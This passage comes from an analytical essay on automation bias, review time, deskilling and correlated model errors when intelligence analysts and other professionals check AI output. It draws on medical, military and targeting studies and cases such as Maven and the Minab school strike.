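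A reader can catch a wrong answer by checking the evidence behind it, if that evidence bears on whether the answer is right. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician first answered 16 questions without help. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

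Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They were not simply deferring to CORA, because they kept their own right answer about 65 percent of the time when CORA was wrong. But their behavior varied greatly with what they thought of the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
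|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer in its sources, and on 66 percent of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians who had the correct view gave it up about two times in three.

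The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomly assign whether physicians thought the sources supported CORA's answer, so a physician who was already leaning toward that answer may have read the sources more generously. The pattern is still plausible, and it will be familiar to analysts who remember the Curveball case.

### Soldiers and students of intelligence

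People deferred less in experiments built around a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

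People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, most often when the adviser was a fully trained human. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a modest amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and a lot makes them more careful. But the rate includes changes for the better as well as for the worse, so it is better evidence of who relied on AI than of who relied on it wrongly.

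Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered cases in the easier rounds, where a person could confirm the right answer by eye, in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The public wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 9.0 percent of these cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill at the task and other differences, the estimates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets.

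The cadets' training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the study cannot prove it. The surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished theirs. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because every warning or piece of advice came after the person had looked at the aircraft.

These respondents had committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which may be why they deferred to it less than the students in the simulator did, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The CIA's planned AI co-workers would draft key judgments for analysts, who could easily see the machine's answer before forming their own. If the order matters, the aircraft experiments understate the risk for those analysts.

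*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to an analyst's job. The researchers recruited German soldiers through a master's program in intelligence and kept results from 29 of them. The soldiers had half an hour to assess the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions, summarized articles and labeled names and places, and the other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers scored their work against a standard set by seven experienced analysts, who took nearly four hours on average.

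The soldiers with AI gave better answers, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The AI helped mainly on factual questions, such as who was responsible or what weapons the Americans fired in response. Nitzl and colleagues found no clear benefit on questions that called for a longer argument. Although the soldiers with AI were more accurate, they were no more confident.

The tool gave wrong answers to two trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, when none had, and the tool searched for a passage that could serve as an answer. The experiment was designed to measure the value of AI and did not plant errors systematically, so it provides little evidence of how well analysts catch them. Its results fit the worry about long-range work fairly well, because a two-year estimate consists mostly of argument. But with so few participants,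 the experiment could have missed a modest benefit on the harder questions.

### Good advice that people reject

People can make deadly mistakes by rejecting a machine's answer as well as by accepting it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because of faults in their automated identification. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

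In the West Point comparison, participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets and the public both turned down correct advice in about 45 percent of the cases where the AI contradicted them. Cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice, but no better at accepting good advice. Some of this reluctance may have been ordinary confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI.

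Physicians have also failed to benefit from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (figures as reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The physicians who had the model either failed to get its best answers or did not believe them.

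*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

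This comparison is demanding, but it is the right one for testing the claim that a human reviewer makes a machine's output more accurate. The trusting reader in the formula improves from 70 to 91 percent, yet would count as a near failure because 91 percent is less than a point above the machine's own score. The physicians who used CORA gained 12 points and still finished below CORA alone, which was right on about 87 percent of the questions that three physicians rated. A stronger AI makes the combination worse, and the formula suggests this is because people have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. People who know more than the machine are probably also better at telling which of its answers to reject.

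Most of those experiments used weaker AI than agencies have now. As models improve, human involvement will presumably lower accuracy on more tasks. For questions with quick, checkable answers, that is a serious argument for leaving people out. The argument is weaker for a two-year estimate on Tavora, because nobody yet knows whether the analyst or the machine forecasts better.

The deference seen in experiments may not always appear at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared notes by specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who had not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart little better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the specialists had not simply copied the chatbot. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the chatbot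 and the specialists usually agreed, so the result is better evidence against routine copying than evidence that doctors would catch a bad assessment.

### What makes people check

Telling people to be careful does little to reduce errors. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs. Some were told to verify all of the aid's output, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each of its directions. Neither measure reduced errors, nor did working in pairs. Pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone, perhaps because each partner relied on the other.

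Teaching students about automation bias worked better. Those who learned what the two errors were and how to avoid them followed wrong directions 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 times after ordinary instructions. They missed just as many events that the system didn't announce. A short lesson can apparently make people question the advice they get, but not check for problems when they get none.

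Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel responsible. These results suggest that an agency would gain little by adding a signature line to each report.

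Explanations of AI advice help in some studies and mislead in others. The medical paper *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. The CORA citations had a similar effect when they seemed to support a wrong answer.

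Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found a more favorable result at the National Intelligence University. Experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI explained its recommendations more fully. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose, perhaps because choosing kept them engaged with the task. They reported relying more on the AI when it explained itself, but their decisions did not show this. These findings are compatible with the medical ones if an explanation helps mainly when it gives the reader something to test, and harms when it only makes an answer more persuasive.

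Asking a language model for rival explanations takes little effort and would force some reflection. But *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that these models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. An analyst who receives five polished accounts of why Tavora's generals met has more to check, and may feel well informed without having checked any of them.

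A warning specific to each answer seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a colored traffic light and a rating that averaged the judgments of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

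The traffic light showed physicians where to look, which general advice to be careful cannot do. It also gave them new information, so the gain does not show that they reflected more. The light depends on the other models detecting the first one's errors. Planted errors are probably easier to detect than a mistake that all the models would make, in which case the light would be green.

The remaining remedy is to have people answer before they see the machine's answer. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy, though it makes sense as a defense against anchoring. In a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, clinicians received AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but clinicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The physicians who used CORA had also answered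 first, and they still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Answering first also leaves a record. If Tavora's analyst writes down "65 percent" before opening the draft, and the published estimate is 40, the office can later see whether the machine's draft corrected a mistake or caused one. With enough such records, the office could estimate a, b and q for its own staff instead of using values from radiologists. It could do this much sooner for daily items than for two-year estimates.

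## Reviewing more output in less time

Analysts need time to reach their own answer before they open the AI's draft, and AI could leave them much less time for each report. Suppose an agency has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking reports, or 1,800 minutes in all. If the agency produces 60 reports a day, each report can get 30 minutes, enough to open the cables behind the main claims and ask the author a question. If AI raises output to 600 reports a day, each gets three minutes, barely enough to read it once.

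This squeeze comes from volume, since faster drafting alone would leave more time for checking. Suppose the morning item on Tavora is due at 6 a.m. and the analyst's shift starts at 10 p.m. If AI cuts drafting from six hours to one, the time left for checking rises from two hours to seven. The agency loses this gain if it moves the deadline to midnight, or if it asks for seven items instead of one, because the analyst then drafts for seven hours and has under nine minutes to check each item.

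Reviewers may not work any faster even when analysts do. If the five reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each report, they clear 60 reports a day and 540 pile up. After a five-day week they would have a backlog of 2,700, or 45 days' work. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief also finds that validation and coordination have not sped up along with drafting. It proposes fewer handoffs between offices and more direct contact with policymakers, but notes that handoffs provide control as well as causing delay, so an agency that removes them has to put the control somewhere else.

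### What to do with 600 reports

The agency could skim everything, check a sample, hire reviewers, let another AI do some of the checking, or publish less. To compare these, suppose one report in 20 contains a serious error, and that each extra minute of checking helps a little less than the one before:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−minutes/10)

A reviewer then finds 95 percent of errors in 30 minutes and 26 percent in three minutes. Suppose also that the second AI flags 80 percent of the bad reports and 5 percent of the good ones. People would have about 52 flagged reports to check and 34 minutes for each.

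| Response | Errors found per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 60 reports, 30 minutes each | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| Skim all 600 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| Check a random 60 of the 600 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| Hire 45 more reviewers | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Let a second AI choose what people check | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| The same, but the second AI flags only 30 percent of bad reports | 8.9 | 21.1 |
| Publish only 60 | 2.9 | 0.15 |

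Skimming beats sampling here only because the formula assumes that the first minutes of a review catch the most errors. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find and open the original cable, a three-minute review will never catch an error that is visible only in the cable. Curveball's reports were consistent and technically plausible, so a quick reader would have passed them. Sampling leaves 90 percent of the reports unchecked, but it lets the agency estimate how many errors it is publishing, which skimming does not.

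Of the options in the table, hiring reviewers works best but is the hardest to do. Anyone who can judge a report on Tavora could also be writing estimates, so to find fifty reviewers, the agency might end up taking staff from long-range work to check daily items.

Using a second AI to check the first is a good and cheap solution unless the two tend to make the same mistakes, as in the table's 30 percent row. Limiting output keeps the number of errors low, but somebody has to decide which 540 reports not to write before knowing what they would have contained. An official who wants one of those reports can ask a chatbot instead, and nobody will review the answer.

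### Hurried people and machine advice

The table is based on the assumption that hurrying only makes reviewers less thorough. It might also make them rely more on the machine, and several experiments have tested this.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people 20 minutes of online logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation with each puzzle, some saw them only after giving their own answer, and some got a mixture. Some people in each group saw timers, one of which suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

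| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Flawed advice followed without timers | Flawed advice followed with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI advice first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, the timers made them much more likely to follow flawed advice. The increase was smaller, and only marginal, among people who answered before seeing the advice. But compared with no AI, seeing the advice first also raised accuracy by 11 points without timers and 23 points with them. The accuracy scores give half credit for the second-best medicine. An agency in this position would see its average accuracy hold up well under time pressure while its staff got worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

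Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, therefore recommends showing hurried people the advice first, since they are quicker and about as accurate. That makes sense if all mistakes are about equally serious, but less sense for an agency whose worst mistakes are likely to be the ones its AI also makes.

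In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same participants and found no clear increase in reliance, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed. Each block lasted only five minutes, so the experiment can't reliably predict office habits, but it suggests that careful review may not return on its own when a crisis ends.

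Swaroop and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern when people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Less time to form that first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider it usually reduced reliance. People in a hurry may tend to keep whatever answer they have first, which would explain much of both studies' results. When the AI's draft is already on the screen, that first answer is the AI's.

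Experts show some of the same effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with predictions from a working AI system. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the pathologists made half of their estimates under a time limit. The AI's predictions influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and the pathologists relied on the AI more when their time was limited.

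The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7 percent of the AI-assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes give different numbers.

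Pressure can also make people worse at using AI advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure were worse both at adopting the AI's answer when it was right and at keeping their own when the AI was wrong. Those under financial pressure took 40 percent longer over their first answer but also used the advice less well. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people also deliberated longer when more was at stake, and they deferred more to wrong advice, though the second result was only a trend. Together, the two experiments suggest that reviewers with more time won't necessarily use it to test the AI's answer, and may instead use it to talk themselves into agreeing.

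So the effect of time pressure on reliance depends on the task and on who answers first. One older study that Rosbach and colleagues cite found more dependence on automation under time limits, and another found less. Reliance also varied among pathologists, and those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into those who often followed flawed advice and those who rarely did. Even under time pressure, the second group was more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. This is partly because of how the groups were defined, since people who follow less bad advice make fewer mistakes. But when the researchers sorted people by their behavior in the first half of the session, the difference persisted in the second half. An exploratory analysis suggested that the first group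 would benefit from having to answer before seeing the advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 70 percent when they answered first and 55 percent when they saw the advice first. An agency could therefore use its limited review time to make certain people slow down on certain questions, if it could identify those people and questions.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and used time limits to create pressure. None gave people ten times their usual number of reports for months, which is closer to what agencies are planning.

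### Choosing targets in war

Armies have already used AI to increase output where mistakes kill people. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for a 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had found that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

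The five reviewers in the example could check 37,000 names in a week at 20 seconds each, but would need 617 working days at 30 minutes each. The check the officer described also couldn't show whether someone was a militant, because it only confirmed that he was a man. If the account is accurate, the hurried review failed to catch the AI's errors.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since requiring an independent examination does not determine how long the examination lasts.

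In the 2026 war with Iran, AI supported American strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Cipher Brief. Most of this work went through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, credits Maven with supporting almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supporting" could mean anything from displaying a target on a map to proposing it. It would be more informative to know how many people reviewed these targets and how long they took, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published either.

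The U.S. military reduced its specialist review of risks to civilians. A program begun in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analyzing the risks to them before an attack, but the administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign against Iran, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). In a six-hour day, one person would have about a minute for each of 340 targets. This is not an estimate of actual review time, because other staff review targets too, but specialist checking shrank while output rose a great deal.

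### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and reportedly killed more than 120 children. The American military has not formally accepted responsibility, although CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The most specific explanation, reported by Bloomberg and relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, is that military databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility after it had become a school.

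Old data is therefore the best-supported cause, but the AI's part is less clear. According to the same account, Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself. After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes so that the system could reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building was in civilian use. This suggests that the earlier version did such checks poorly or not at all. If so, Maven failed to catch a mistake that people had left in the database, rather than inventing a target.

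Nobody has shown that speed caused the error. An opening-day strike on a fixed building was probably planned in advance, so there may have been plenty of time to recheck the target. But a military that intends to hit thousands of targets must recheck thousands of database entries, and entries that look settled are easy to skip. CENTCOM has since strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before it authorizes strikes, which suggests it considered the old ones inadequate.

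The military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers were still demanding the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released them by late September. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much time anyone spent on this target or what Maven displayed about it.

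A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion. As Anzalone (2026) describes in *UN Report*, it rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on a neighboring military facility. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Old data could still explain the strike, since a crew that believed the database would also have aimed at that building on purpose. The finding bears on whether the attackers did enough to verify their target, which the law requires even when a record is out of date.

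AI was more directly involved in an earlier case, the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports the survivor's account that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people fatally misinterpreted what it meant. They made that decision quickly, during a raid, about a vehicle they would not otherwise have seen.

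Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterward, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used AI is classified, so the increase could also reflect more strikes or looser rules. The finding casts doubt on the promise that AI would make strikes safer, but it is weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous.

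Officials answer most of these concerns by saying that a human decides. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI controlling it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Short review times support their doubts. Deptula's distinction is clear when a commander has an hour to examine a target, but when the commander has 20 seconds, the AI may be controlling most decisions that a person formally makes.

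### What waiting costs

Slow analysis also kills people. A warning is useless if it arrives after the attack, and a force that takes longer than its enemy to find and strike a missile launcher may lose soldiers to the missile. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants urgent policy attention to military autonomy, concedes that there is a serious case for AI that shortens decision cycles. Joseph Votel, another retired general, favors AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can in the same time. The Cipher Brief's piece on flattening the process cites 25 years of counterterrorism, in which analysts and operators worked together in near real time because the formal sequence was too slow.

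Minab was partly a failure of slow work, because nobody updated the record after the building became a school. An AI that compared every entry with recent images and public information could find and correct outdated entries much faster than the people responsible for them. The changes to Maven are an attempt to do this.

The formula for finding errors gives a rough idea of how long an agency should keep checking. If one report in 20 starts out with a serious error, the chance that it still has one after t minutes is 0.05 × e^(−t/10). Another minute is worthwhile while it prevents more harm than a minute's delay causes. The agency should therefore stop at

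t = 10 × ln(0.005 × R)

where R is the number of minutes of delay that would do as much harm as one serious error. If R is 200 or less, the agency should send the report unchecked. If R is 1,000, it should spend about 16 minutes, and if R is 100,000, which is about ten weeks, it should spend about an hour. Three minutes is the right amount only when an error does as much harm as four and a half hours' delay. That may be true of a routine item on Tavora's bank queues, but it is absurd for a two-year estimate, which could wait ten weeks with little harm.

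Targets also differ in how much time they allow for review. A commander who sees an unknown vehicle near troops may have to decide in seconds, because waiting could get those troops killed. A building does not move, so the people who maintain the target list can recheck its entry long before anyone fires.

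## Lost practice and shared errors in institutions that rely on AI

Extra time helps reviewers only if they know what to look for. Someone with half an hour for the Tavora item can open the original cable, but must still notice that a source who describes a cabinet meeting in great detail was probably not in the room. Analysts learn this mostly by reading cables and writing reports, which is the work AI is taking over. This loss of practice builds up over years, and so does the tendency of offices that rely on similar models to make the same mistakes.

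### How reviewers learn to review

A junior analyst may read forty cables to write five sentences about Tavora. Most go unused, but the analyst learns which embassy contact exaggerates and what an ordinary week in the capital looks like. An editor then cuts a line about the generals and explains why. Ten years later, the analyst has the editor's job. If AI writes the five sentences, the analyst may open only the three cables it cites and learn much less from the other 37.

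Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker doesn't need to know how to read a cable, because the agency's analysts do. On this view, an agency that lets a model write the first draft delegates part of the work again. But the agency can judge the model's work only if some of its own people could have done it.

A problem could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose careers at an agency last 20 years, the staff are spread evenly across them, and analysts become reviewers after ten. If analysts hired from this year on never draft reports, the first reviewer with no drafting experience starts in ten years. After 15 years, half of the reviewers have never drafted a report, and after 20 years none of them have. An evaluation in the third year would miss any effect on the quality of reviewing, because none of the new analysts would be reviewers yet.

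Ordinary results might not reveal much even then. Take the trusting reader from the earlier formula, who is right 70 percent of the time alone and uses a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose lost practice cuts the reader's own accuracy to 50 percent and raises the share of wrong answers the reader accepts from 70 to 80 percent. Joint accuracy is then

0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8875

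That is only two points lower than before. But in 1,000 cases the reader now corrects 10 of the machine's 100 mistakes instead of 21, and changes more right answers to wrong ones than he or she corrects. If the machine fails, the office's accuracy falls to 50 percent.

The skills that matter are the ones people need to catch AI's errors or to work without it. Some other skills aren't worth maintaining, such as formatting citations if AI does it perfectly.

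### Doctors who worked without AI again

The most direct evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the colon looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while an AI system draws a box around anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other measured differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were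 still about 31 percent lower.

The researchers did not randomize when doctors would have AI, so the two periods may also have differed in other ways. The season changed, and the patients may have too. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even with the same skill.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimeters across.

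| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterward than before. The confidence intervals rule out a fall in the odds as large as the Polish estimate, but not a 20 percent fall.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. They also point to an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved across the screen less when they used AI, a habit that could plausibly carry over to the next patient.

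The Norwegian trial was also less likely to find a loss than its size suggests. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and on average the last phase came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, which are presumably the easiest to miss.

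AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not. If analysts respond the same way, AI might widen the gap between strong and weak analysts while average performance holds steady.

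The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that using AI destroys skill. It also applies only roughly to intelligence work, where AI could take away more practice. A doctor using AI during a colonoscopy still steers the camera and looks at the whole colon, while an analyst who starts from an AI draft can skip most of the reading. But knowledge of a country's politics may fade more slowly than the habit of scanning a screen.

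Institutions can guard against lost practice by keeping some work free of AI. This probably helps new analysts, who would otherwise never draft at all, but it may not be enough for experienced ones. The Polish doctors were already doing many examinations without AI, and if their decline was real, that practice did not prevent it.

### Fewer apprentices

Institutions may also train fewer people. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, used a language model to identify AI-assisted papers among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 on other teams. The number of established scientists differed less, averaging 3.58 on teams that used AI and 4.01 on other teams.

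Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders sooner, after an expected 7.3 years instead of 8.7. That may be because AI made them more capable, or because ambitious people adopted it first. Earlier promotion is good for the scientists in either case, but an intelligence agency that followed the same pattern would have fewer apprentices and would make them reviewers earlier. The CIA had the opposite problem in 2006, when it had ten new analysts for every veteran, too many for the experienced staff to teach. Cutting recruitment would solve that problem for a few years and then leave the agency short of experienced people again.

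### Ten analysts who count as fewer than two

Agencies can tolerate some weak reviewers if other people make different mistakes. Suppose ten analysts each estimate how much foreign currency Tavora will hold in a year. Let σ² be the variance of each analyst's error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two analysts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average of n estimates adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

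[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the ten analysts' errors are independent, the variance of their average is 0.10σ². If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the variance is 0.64σ², about the same as for 1.6 independent analysts. If each analyst typically misses by $1 billion, the average misses by about $0.32 billion in the first case and $0.80 billion in the second. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because the average of a thousand with the same correlation would still have a variance of 0.60σ².

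People's errors are never fully independent, even without AI. In 2002, analysts across the American intelligence agencies shared mistaken assumptions about Saddam Hussein. Measurements of language models suggest that AI could make people's errors more correlated than they already are.

### How alike the models are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of judges by the bracket in the variance formula, after multiplying that bracket by the same number, gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

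9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

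Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found much the same result, about two effective votes, on a task with definite right answers. Ten human annotators did better, and were worth roughly four to six independent judges on Kohli's three sets of sentences. Those annotators were strangers to one another, though, and analysts who have trained together for years would probably judge more alike.

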